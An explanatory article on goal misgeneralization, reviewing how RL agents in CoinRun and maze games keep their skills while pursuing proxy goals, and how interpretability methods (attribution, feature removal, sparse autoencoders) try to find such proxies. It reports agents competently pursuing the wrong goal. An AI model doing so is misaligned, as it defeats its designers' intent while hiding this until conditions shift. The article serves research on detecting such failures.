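# Tracing proxy goals inside agents that learned the wrong goal

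## Goal misgeneralization and the agents studied

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained agent, in conditions it did not meet in training, keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

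Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They had earlier called it "objective robustness failure" and took the present name from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Since then, several groups have looked inside such agents to find what makes them pursue the wrong goal. This work has practical value because people discovered the CoinRun agent's habit only by moving the coin and watching, and letting an agent pursue the wrong goal might do serious harm outside a video game.

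### Reward, actor and critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation (here the pixels of a game screen), takes an action such as jumping to the right, and gets a number called the reward. One run of the game is an episode. The agent's rule for turning observations into actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy until the total reward is high. In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The reward is only a number, so the agent isn't told what it was rewarded for.

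Langosco and colleagues trained their game-playing agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method of the actor-critic type. The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible action. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ was 0.999, so a reward of 10 that is 100 steps away counts for about 9. In each round of training, the agent plays for a few hundred steps in many copies of the game at once. The algorithm then compares the rewards that followed each action with the critic's estimate, and makes the action more probable if it did better than estimated and less probable if it did worse. PPO limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. The algorithm also moves the critic's estimates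 towards the returns that the agent actually got.

After training, the critic plays no role in choosing actions, but it still shares a convolutional network with the actor. This network processes the image, and the actor and critic are small networks on top of it. A pattern in the shared layers may affect the value estimate, the actions, both or neither, so evidence about the critic is not enough to draw conclusions about the actor. In CoinRun, for example, the critic responds to the wall at the end of the level, while the actor just keeps going right.

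### Competence in the service of a proxy

The intended goal is the one that the designers rewarded and wanted the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is something that coincided with the intended goal in training and that the agent pursues instead. A distribution shift is a change between the situations in training and later ones. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, after such a shift, the agent acts competently but pursues a proxy goal and so earns little reward. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which depends on whether a goal-directed policy explains the agent's path better than an unoptimized one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) fairly criticizes them for defining goal-directedness formally but leaving open what counts as low reward.

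Most failures after a distribution shift are capability failures, in which the agent loses the skill to pursue any goal and dies, gets stuck or acts at random. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that failed this way when they changed the contrast of its view of the game. An agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal can do worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its observations were flipped upside down, it got stuck. When its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring far below a random policy.

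The CoinRun reward was correct. The agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out in using the same example. In specification gaming, which is better known, an agent scores highly on a reward that does not capture what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores poorly after the shift on the same reward it was trained on.

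*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument that a correct reward may not determine which goal an agent learns. A level is shifted if the intended goal and the proxy goal lie in different places, and α is the share of shifted levels in training. The reward is scaled so that an agent can lose at most 1 per level. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the ordinary levels, because the best route to the proxy is also a best route to the intended goal. It loses at most 1 on each shifted level, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within some margin ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, then a pure proxy-seeker is an acceptable result of training.

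When α is zero, as in the original CoinRun setup, the proxy-seeker is no worse. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Which goal an agent acquires depends on the biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour proxies that rest on simpler features or yield reward more often than the intended goal. They add that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent that has only memorized button presses has no skills to apply to the wrong goal.

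### The four environments

All four come from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games in which a program generates every level. Unless they state otherwise, Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and they report the same behaviour across several random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a network's initial weights.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall. When the coin is moved to a random reachable spot in testing, the agent generally ignores it and goes to the right end anyway. The proxy goal is roughly "move right".

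An agent that runs the length of a level will hit some coins by accident, so the raw score needs a control. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with an invisible coin and found that the agent earned nearly identical reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a retrained agent with a crude policy that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 shifted levels and the crude policy in 55.50%. Their company was promoting a proprietary remedy, but such a small gap hardly exaggerates the agent's interest in coins, and they also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They attribute the 3.63-point gap to skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, which is plausible, though they did not isolate that effect. Langosco and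 colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy blind to it would. It is therefore hard to rule out that the coin slightly attracts the agent.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues instead trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it went on to collect coins placed anywhere. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten seeds, so neither the proxy goal nor the fix seems specific to one codebase.

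The 2% figure has since acquired a life of its own as a sort of dosage, which it should not have. In three small gridworlds modelled on these games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 10% shifted levels in two of them and about 1% in the third. All of these remedies presuppose, moreover, that someone already knows which levels to add. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an adversary that searches for levels on which the agent falls short, though it too works poorly where shifted levels are very rare and it has no means of creating them.)

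**Maze I.** A mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese is placed randomly, the agent still goes to the corner. Varying the goal's position in training helped less quickly than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

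In **Maze II**, the agent learns to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it can't rely on position. The test mazes contain a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

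*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that an agent's apparent preference for colour or shape depends largely on which colour channel it happens to rely on. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek corrected this, simplified the mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents. In their first runs, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. A green line gives much the same signal as a yellow one to an agent that relies on the green channel, but not to one that relies on the red. The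 choice of channel explained only part of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56 in their regression).

In the newest maze work, by contrast, shape tended to guide agents' choices more strongly than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, some of them on two targets in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 combinations. More notably, the choices were so orderly that a single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would pick more often in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Training had not required consistent preferences between objects, but the agents acquired preferences that were more than noise.

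**Keys and Chests.** The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests, and only opening chests brings reward. Training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes reverse that ratio. In testing, the agent collects all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them are useless to it. Occasionally it spends the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which are displayed in a corner of the screen. Keys were a means to the intended goal and appeared more steadily than the reward did, whereas the corner in the cheese maze simply coincided with the goal during training.

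### Activations, features and probes

A network computes in layers. For a given input, each unit in a layer outputs a number called its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a list, or vector, x. A feature is a pattern or direction in these activations that responds to something recognizable, such as a coin. In the simplest case, the feature is a vector v of the same length as x, and the dot product v·x measures how strongly the feature is present.

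Researchers look for directions rather than single units because networks represent many more quantities than they have units. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the result in robot control policies, where each unit mixes parts of many quantities and one quantity, such as a gripper's action, is spread over several units.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. To probe for a visible coin, researchers record the activations x on many frames, label each frame "coin" or "no coin", and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for "coin" frames and negative for the others. Attribution divides an output, such as the value estimate, into the contributions of individual pixels or features. Steering means fixing a feature at a large value while the network runs and observing what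 changes.

### From a feature to a goal

If a probe finds the coin, that shows the coin is detectable in the agent's activations, but even this result is not guaranteed. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tried to have CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agents asked only after mistakes had happened, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin at all. That may be particular to these agents, but if it held generally, the network would contain no representation of the coin for the agent to ignore.

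A feature that can be detected in a network may not affect its output, and correlation is a poor guide to whether it does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares how strongly features are associated with a language model's answers and how much steering them changes those answers. For features selected for their large statistical coefficients, the coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the steering effect in median magnitude, and it had the wrong sign for 21 to 50% of task-feature pairs, depending on the test set. Selecting for large coefficients makes the mismatch look worse, and the results may not carry over to game-playing networks. Still, a wrong sign in at least a fifth of cases is a good reason to intervene on a feature before drawing conclusions about its effect. In an actor-critic agent, it also matters whether the output in question is the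 value estimate or the actions.

A feature can change an agent's actions without representing anything the agent pursues. For example, a monster makes the CoinRun agent jump, but monsters are not its goal. An agent pursues something when its behaviour adapts so as to reach it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) turns this into a test of whether the agent changes course when the coin is put directly in front of it. The standard CoinRun agent carries on to the end of the level, whereas an agent trained with coins in many places goes for the coin. Pursuit in this sense is defined by behaviour. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition of goal misgeneralization does not require an internal representation of a goal, so a search for one might find nothing even in an agent that misgeneralizes.

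The cleanest test of which goal an agent pursues is to run it on a shifted level, but one would like to avoid that. The central question is therefore what someone could have learned from the agent before any shifted level was run. Its behavior in training doesn't help where the coin and the wall always coincide. But the agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek came out of one training procedure with similar skill and different preferences, and after training they differed only in their weights. The information was therefore in the network, in principle. An analyst with only the weights and recordings from ordinary levels would have had to recognize it there without knowing what to look for.

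## Finding the features a CoinRun agent uses

In 2020, researchers at the AI company OpenAI studied which features a CoinRun agent used, without looking for a particular fault. They had the agent's weights and recordings of its ordinary play. They found a feature for coins, which raised the agent's estimate of its chances of success. When others later moved the coin, the same agent ignored it.

### The network and the chosen layer

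The network receives a single 64 × 64 pixel frame and has no memory of earlier ones. To show motion, the original version of CoinRun paints two small squares in the top left corner of the frame, whose shades give the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. Five convolutional layers process the frame, followed by two fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units. The last layer has ten outputs, one for the critic's value estimate and nine for the actor's action scores, so the actor and critic share everything except that layer. The OpenAI team trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, and it failed about 1 level in 200. Because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value estimate amounts to the chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay.

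A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. The team focused on the third convolutional layer, 2b, which has 32 channels, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers. Layer 2b registered where the objects were, while the earlier layers seemed to hold memorized configurations of colour and the later ones mixed combinations of objects that the team could not decipher.

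The features were arranged this neatly partly because the team had simplified the network. They cut a standard design from 12 convolutional layers to five and removed the shortcuts that let information skip layers. Having fewer layers made the most difference, because it gathered the object features in one place instead of spreading them over several layers. An agent built without these changes would probably be harder to interpret.

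### Dividing the value estimate among activations

For a frame x, let A(x) be the activations of layer 2b, and let F be the rest of the network up to the critic's output, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). A quick way to divide V(x) among the activations is to multiply each one by its gradient, the rate at which the value estimate would change if that activation grew slightly. But the gradient describes F only near A(x). If the estimate has already levelled off at its maximum, the gradient is zero even for the features that raised it.

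The team therefore used integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path. The path starts with every activation in the layer at zero and scales them all up together, in a straight line, until they reach A(x). The attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where α is the fraction of the path covered, ∇F is the list of gradients and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The result has one number for each channel at each position.

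These numbers add up to V(x) − F(0), where F(0) is the value estimate when the whole layer is at zero. By the chain rule, F(αA(x)) changes with α at a rate equal to the sum, over all activations, of each activation times its gradient at that point on the path. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, F(A(x)) − F(0). The team evaluated the gradient at ten points along the path, so the numbers add up to this total only approximately.

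An invented layer with two activations shows the arithmetic. Let c respond to coins and b to buzzsaws, which are stationary blades that kill the agent, and suppose that

F(c, b) = 0.5 + min(0.4, 0.2c − 0.1b)

A coin raises the estimate, a buzzsaw lowers it, and the estimate cannot exceed 0.9. In a frame with c = 5 and b = 2, the term 0.2c − 0.1b is 0.8, so the cap applies and V = 0.9. The gradient there is zero for both activations, and the quick method would credit neither of them. Along the path from (0, 0) to (5, 2), the term is 0.8α, which stays below the cap for the first half of the way. In that half the gradients are 0.2 and −0.1, and in the second half they are zero, so their averages are 0.1 and −0.05. The attributions are then

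- coin: 5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- buzzsaw: 2 × (−0.05) = −0.1

and their sum is 0.4, which equals 0.9 − 0.5.

A feature's attribution can differ from the effect of removing that feature. In this example, the buzzsaw's attribution is −0.1, but setting b to zero leaves V at 0.9 because the cap still applies. Setting c to zero lowers V to 0.3, a drop of 0.6 rather than the attributed 0.5. To learn what a network does without a feature, one has to remove it, which the team did next.

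### Grouping and labelling the features

Integrated gradients produce too many numbers to read, so the team condensed them with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They sampled a few thousand frames from the agent's play and arranged the attributions in a table M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. NMF approximates M by a product WH of two smaller tables without negative entries. Each row of H is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of channels, and W gives the amount of each direction at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the team separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows.

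The team also applied the same factorization to the activations themselves. Many of the sixteen directions it produced represented scenery, such as the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes, though the coin and the buzzsaw also appeared. When they factorized the attributions into only four directions, they got buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a direction for the agent or enemies moving right. Attribution favours features that affect the output over those that are merely active. The team chose their directions by attribution to the value estimate, so they could have missed a feature that affected only the actions, although the method works just as well on the actor's scores.

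To label each direction, the team found the positions in the sampled frames where it responded most strongly and looked at the surrounding patches. If the patches all showed coins, they labelled the direction "coin". They had first tried to generate a picture for each direction by adjusting random noise until the direction responded strongly, but this produced only shapeless clouds of colour. They attributed this to CoinRun requiring little visual skill, so that the network can rely on small configurations of pixels that identify objects on game screens but behave unpredictably on other images.

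A patch shows a feature only at its strongest and with little context, so the team also looked for the strongest response at each position on the screen. The coin feature responded strongly to coins, but it also responded to the speed square in the top left corner when that square was white, which means the agent is moving right at full speed. Given what we now know about the agent, this suggests it may have confused coins with moving right. The overlap alone does not show that, however, because several features in this network detected unrelated things in different parts of the screen. The left half of the resulting display was mostly blank because the agent is always at the centre of the frame and the coin is never behind it, so the recordings could not show how the feature would respond to a coin on the left.

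As expected, the coin feature had positive value attribution, because a coin in view raised the estimated chance of success. This was clearest when the network mistook part of the background for a coin. The team found the error by searching for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from the critic's estimate. A curved yellow-brown shape had appeared next to a wall, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. In another frame, the network mistook the agent itself, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error changed what the agent did, which the team attributed to how briefly they lasted.

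Attribution was also concentrated. In one frame, the ten largest combinations of position and channel made up more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. But the signs did not always make sense. For example, the buzzsaw feature in that frame had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. The team's best guess was that this happens when things occur together in training, as coins and long walls do at the end of every level.

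### Removing a feature from the weights

To test their labels, the team edited the network so that it could no longer use a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. With v = (0, 1, 0), for instance, the activations (3, 5, 2) become (3, 0, 2). The team multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P, which has the same effect as removing v from that layer's input on every frame. They did no retraining. The directions lay close to single channels, so the edit roughly amounted to disconnecting one channel from the next layer.

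One copy of the agent was blinded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left, and each was run on 10,000 levels. The original agent was also run on levels where the buzzsaws were invisible. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, broken down by what it hit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
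| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures at buzzsaws rose about 34-fold, and no other kind of failure rose. The second edit was slightly less selective. Failures at enemies moving right also rose, but this may be because an enemy can turn round after the agent fails to react to it. These results are much stronger evidence than the attributions, because they concern the agent's actions. The team had found the buzzsaw feature through its effect on the critic, and the edit showed that the actor depended on it too.

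Still, the edit did not make the agent fully blind to buzzsaws. When the buzzsaws were invisible, leaving the agent with no information about them, it failed at them on 32.20% of levels. The edit produced about 39% of the increase in failures that invisible buzzsaws caused. The team tried repeating the procedure, but could not get beyond roughly 50% without damaging other skills. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. So when removing a feature changes nothing, the network may not use that information, or it may get the same information elsewhere.

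The team reported no edit that blinded the agent to coins, although they had the direction they needed to make one. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, specifies that a level ends when the agent dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Once blinded, an agent that steers by the coin should sometimes miss it and wander near the end of the level until time runs out, while an agent that simply runs to the right would still collect the coin because it lies in the agent's path. So if the edit had lowered the value estimate near coins but left the completion rate unchanged, the team would have had reason to suspect that the coin mattered to the critic and not to the actor.

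That test needs only ordinary levels, and nobody has to guess the proxy goal, since the designers know what they rewarded and can check whether the agent uses it. But an unchanged completion rate would not have proved that the agent wasn't pursuing coins. The network might have had a second coin detector, which the team could have checked for by making the coins invisible, as they did with the buzzsaws. The agent might also have learned where the coins always are and found them without seeing them. A sharp rise in levels that ran out of time would have been easier to interpret, as evidence that the agent relied on seeing the coin.

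### The diversity hypothesis

The features the team could interpret in layer 2b represented objects, whose arrangement CoinRun randomizes from level to level. The drawings of the objects and the rules of the game hardly vary, and the team found little they could interpret in the layers that seemed to handle them. Their "diversity hypothesis" is that a network develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. They reasoned that a network trained on too little variety can memorize particular cases and doesn't need to develop general features. They expected that enough variety would only tend to produce interpretable features, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

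To test this, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently judged eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. They considered whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its value attributions made sense. The figures below are averaged over the two agents, and those for the features are also averaged over the two researchers.

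| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so those trained on few levels were skilled only on levels they had already seen. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as though the network had memorized the number of steps remaining. The agent's features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

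The trend is clear, but the judgements behind it are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable, while the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The team acknowledged that the blinding was imperfect, since a smooth value curve reveals that an agent has memorized its levels. They also stopped collecting judgements once the trend looked clear to them, which introduces selection bias. They described the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven. They also tried to add visual variety by training on randomly generated drawings of the objects, but this did not improve the pictures they generated from noise, which suggested to them that the hypothesis needs refining.

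The researchers gave a feature a lower rating if its attributions did not make sense, for example if a background object raised the value estimate. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent has memorized its levels, but it could make proxy goals harder to find. A proxy may well be something that should not matter, so a rater with a firm idea of the intended goal could dismiss the relevant feature as noise. The hypothesis also gives little reason to expect separate, readable features for "go to the coin" and "go to the end", because CoinRun varies the layout of its levels but always puts the coin at the end.

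### What sparse autoencoders have added

NMF gave the OpenAI team at most sixteen directions from 32 channels. To look for more features than a network has units, researchers now usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained to reproduce the activations x of the first by way of a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. In one common form,

z = TopK(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

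where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z, called a latent, is a candidate feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. The hope is that a unit which mixes several features will come apart into latents that each stand for one.

The closest follow-up on a game-playing agent is a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarized in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*. It examines an agent that plays Heist, another Procgen game, using a five-layer convolutional network modelled on the OpenAI team's. To reach a gem, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening locks along the way. In a test maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still collected the blue key first 93% of the time. The Keys and Chests agent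 similarly collected keys it did not need.

The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths, rather than each key having its own channel. When different objects were placed one at a time at the end of a T-shaped maze, a channel's activity rose and fell in almost the same way for each of them, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the two layers studied. SAEs with four latents per channel did not separate the objects either, and single latents could redirect the agent towards several of them. The thesis treats this as confirmation that the network shares its channels between objects. This gives some support, but an SAE that large could reconstruct the activations almost perfectly by more or less copying the channels, and these SAEs explained nearly all the variance.

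Tracking average activations through whole episodes revealed the arrangement. Activations were strongly negative in the regions the agent had yet to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. Adding one constant to every activation in a late layer changed the agent's first choice from the blue key to the green one in 94% of runs. Setting the activations to zero in chosen regions kept the agent out of them every time, although nothing blocked its way. Most of the successful interventions on single channels or latents needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they are weaker evidence of how the agent ordinarily works. Nearly all the results come from one saved version of one agent. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that each object has its own direction and that a stronger activation only means more of that object.

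SAEs did not improve on the network's own channels in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on an agent with 32 channels per layer. Every interpretable latent they found already existed as a single channel. For features that predicted the agent's next move, the SAE latents' F1 scores were on average 5.9 points lower than the channels' scores. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is right when it is active) with recall (how many of the relevant cases it catches).

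Taufeeque and colleagues learned more from ordinary probes. A probe for the direction in which each box would move had an F1 score of 86.4%, and when they edited the activations to change the probe's output, the agent's action changed to match in 49.3% of cases. A probe for which box the agent would push next scored 74.2%, but the corresponding edits worked only 5.5% of the time. Judging by the F1 scores alone, a researcher would have thought both probes had found parts of the agent's plan.

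*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, written by Coleman DuPlessie in a student research programme at MIT, studies agents that play Ms. Pacman. The agents are deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and choose the highest, so they have no separate actor and critic. The paper describes two latents in detail. One is active when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it discourages turning back. The other is active when the player is losing its last life, and it pushes the joystick up and to the right, but the game ignores the joystick at that moment. So a feature can have a clear and consistent effect on a network's output without affecting what the agent achieves.

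*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) reports that about 70–85% of latents were "dead", meaning they never activated, across 24 agents with 2,048 latents each. The best agents had a moderate number of live latents, between 400 and 550 according to *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025), and the relation explained about a third of the variation in scores (R² = 0.33). One possible reason is that the game needs only about 400 features. But the layer under study has 512 units, and DuPlessie also raises the possibility that the network hardly packs extra features into its units at all. An SAE would then have few combined features to separate, which would fit the Sokoban result.

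Two papers studied small networks that solve puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that an SAE did not divide a Sudoku-solving network into separate features for the puzzle's rules. For most of the leading latents, the correlation with the best-matching property was at most 1.3 times the correlation with the next best. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success with an agent for the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent has to sort shapes into four buckets according to one of two secret rules. It learned to try one rule and switch if the game rejected its first move. One latent was active mainly when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time.

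That latent marks a guess the agent made before it could know the rule, and finding similar latents in an agent with a hidden proxy would be useful. But the headline scores are less impressive than they look. Tan and colleagues grouped the latents that were precise indicators of a bucket. At least one latent in the group was active every time the agent chose that bucket, but the agent had chosen it only 51% of the time when any of them was active. The researchers had also trained the SAE to predict the agent's action scores, so its latents unsurprisingly track actions. They acknowledge that this way of grouping latents is weak and that they tested only two closely related rules.

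The strongest results come from a much more capable system, Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reproduce a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations. They did the same for the attention layers, which move information between squares of the board. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, and the network's own units averaged 2.05. Unlike in the Sokoban agent, the sparse features here were far easier to interpret than the units they replaced.

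Chess also allows a stricter check than looking at examples, because a program can test whether a label is true of a position. A feature labelled as detecting the opponent's knight had 100% precision and recall. Other features were precise but missed most cases. One feature for the square from which the network would move a piece had 88% precision but only 1.7% recall. Lin and colleagues attributed the low recall to several more specific features each covering some of the cases. They then subtracted features one at a time and measured how the probability of each move changed.

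In one position, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, but gave a pawn capture 35.8%. By following the features that influenced each move, Lin and colleagues found that the network gave too much weight to defences that depended on one of White's pawns. This is an error of judgement rather than a wrong goal, but a similar diagnosis would be useful for the CoinRun agent. Lin and colleagues had an advantage over the OpenAI team because they knew from the start that the network had favoured the wrong move.

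## What drives the CoinRun agent's value estimate and its actions

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study of CoinRun, found that seeing a coin raised the agent's estimate of its chances of success. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues, then reported agents that ran past the coin. The group also found that OpenAI's published agent did the same on shifted levels.

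The agent's critic apparently assigned the coin a positive value, yet the agent did not try to get it. Perhaps the coin affected the critic but not the actor, or affected the critic only when it was in its usual place. The group investigated this with OpenAI's tools in 2021 and published cleaner experiments on their own agent in 2022.

### The coin feature on shifted levels

The group computed value attributions on levels where the coin was in a random place, and there the coin generally lost its positive attribution.

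This is odd if the critic adds up contributions from the objects in view. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level appears. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall there, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. On ordinary levels the two networks give the same estimates, because the coin and the wall appear together. But either network would still add the same points for the coin if it appeared somewhere else. If the coin's contribution disappears, it must have depended on the surroundings.

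An invented formula shows one way this can happen. Let c be the activation of a coin feature and w that of a wall feature, and suppose that

F(c, w) = 0.9 + 0.02cw

With c = w = 1, the estimate is 0.92, and integrated gradients attributes 0.01 to each feature. Away from the wall, the same coin gives c = 1 and w = 0, and its attribution is zero. An analyst with only ordinary levels would see that the coin feature contributed positively, but not that its contribution required a wall. Removing the wall feature would reveal this, because the coin's contribution would also vanish, but the analyst would have to think of trying it. OpenAI's agent did have features for walls. Of the sixteen directions that Hilton and colleagues obtained from its activations, one responded to short left-facing walls and one to long ones. None of the four directions they obtained from value attributions represented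 a wall.

The group also repeated the factorization on recordings from shifted levels. Instead of the single coin feature, they got several features whose examples included coins, and some of these features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect a coin regardless of context. This is plausible for OpenAI's network because each unit in layer 2b takes input from a patch 24 pixels square, over a third of the frame's width, so its response to a coin can depend on the coin's surroundings. The group still called these results somewhat inconclusive.

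Following the value estimate through one episode on a shifted level gave a clearer result. The estimate may have risen a little when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall did. The true value after passing the coin is zero for an agent that never turns back, so the critic's estimate was badly wrong where it was highest. A single episode is weak evidence, and the researchers did not claim that it settled the matter.

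### Hilton's objections

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the OpenAI study, had helped the group with its tools. He agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, but he objected to the analysis of the features.

One objection was that the group had mixed two versions of the game. OpenAI's agent was trained on the original CoinRun, which has speed squares in a corner of the frame. The shifted levels came from the Procgen version, which has no speed squares, so the frames were unfamiliar for a reason unrelated to the coin. This may well have mattered, since OpenAI's coin feature also responded to the speed square when it was white. Without the squares, the network may have processed the scenery in that corner as speed information. The 2022 experiments avoid this problem because Langosco and colleagues took both training and test levels from Procgen.

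Hilton also noted that the group had used shifted levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The factorization keeps only the few directions that account for most of the attribution, so it might have dropped a coin direction with a weak but real contribution. He suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and computing the attributions on shifted ones. That would better test the original coin feature, but Hilton and colleagues had found that when something unusual drives the network to extreme outputs, a significant part of the attribution often lies outside the chosen directions. Shifted levels may well produce such frames. The 2022 experiments avoid this problem because they use no directions, but they don't show what happened to OpenAI's coin feature.

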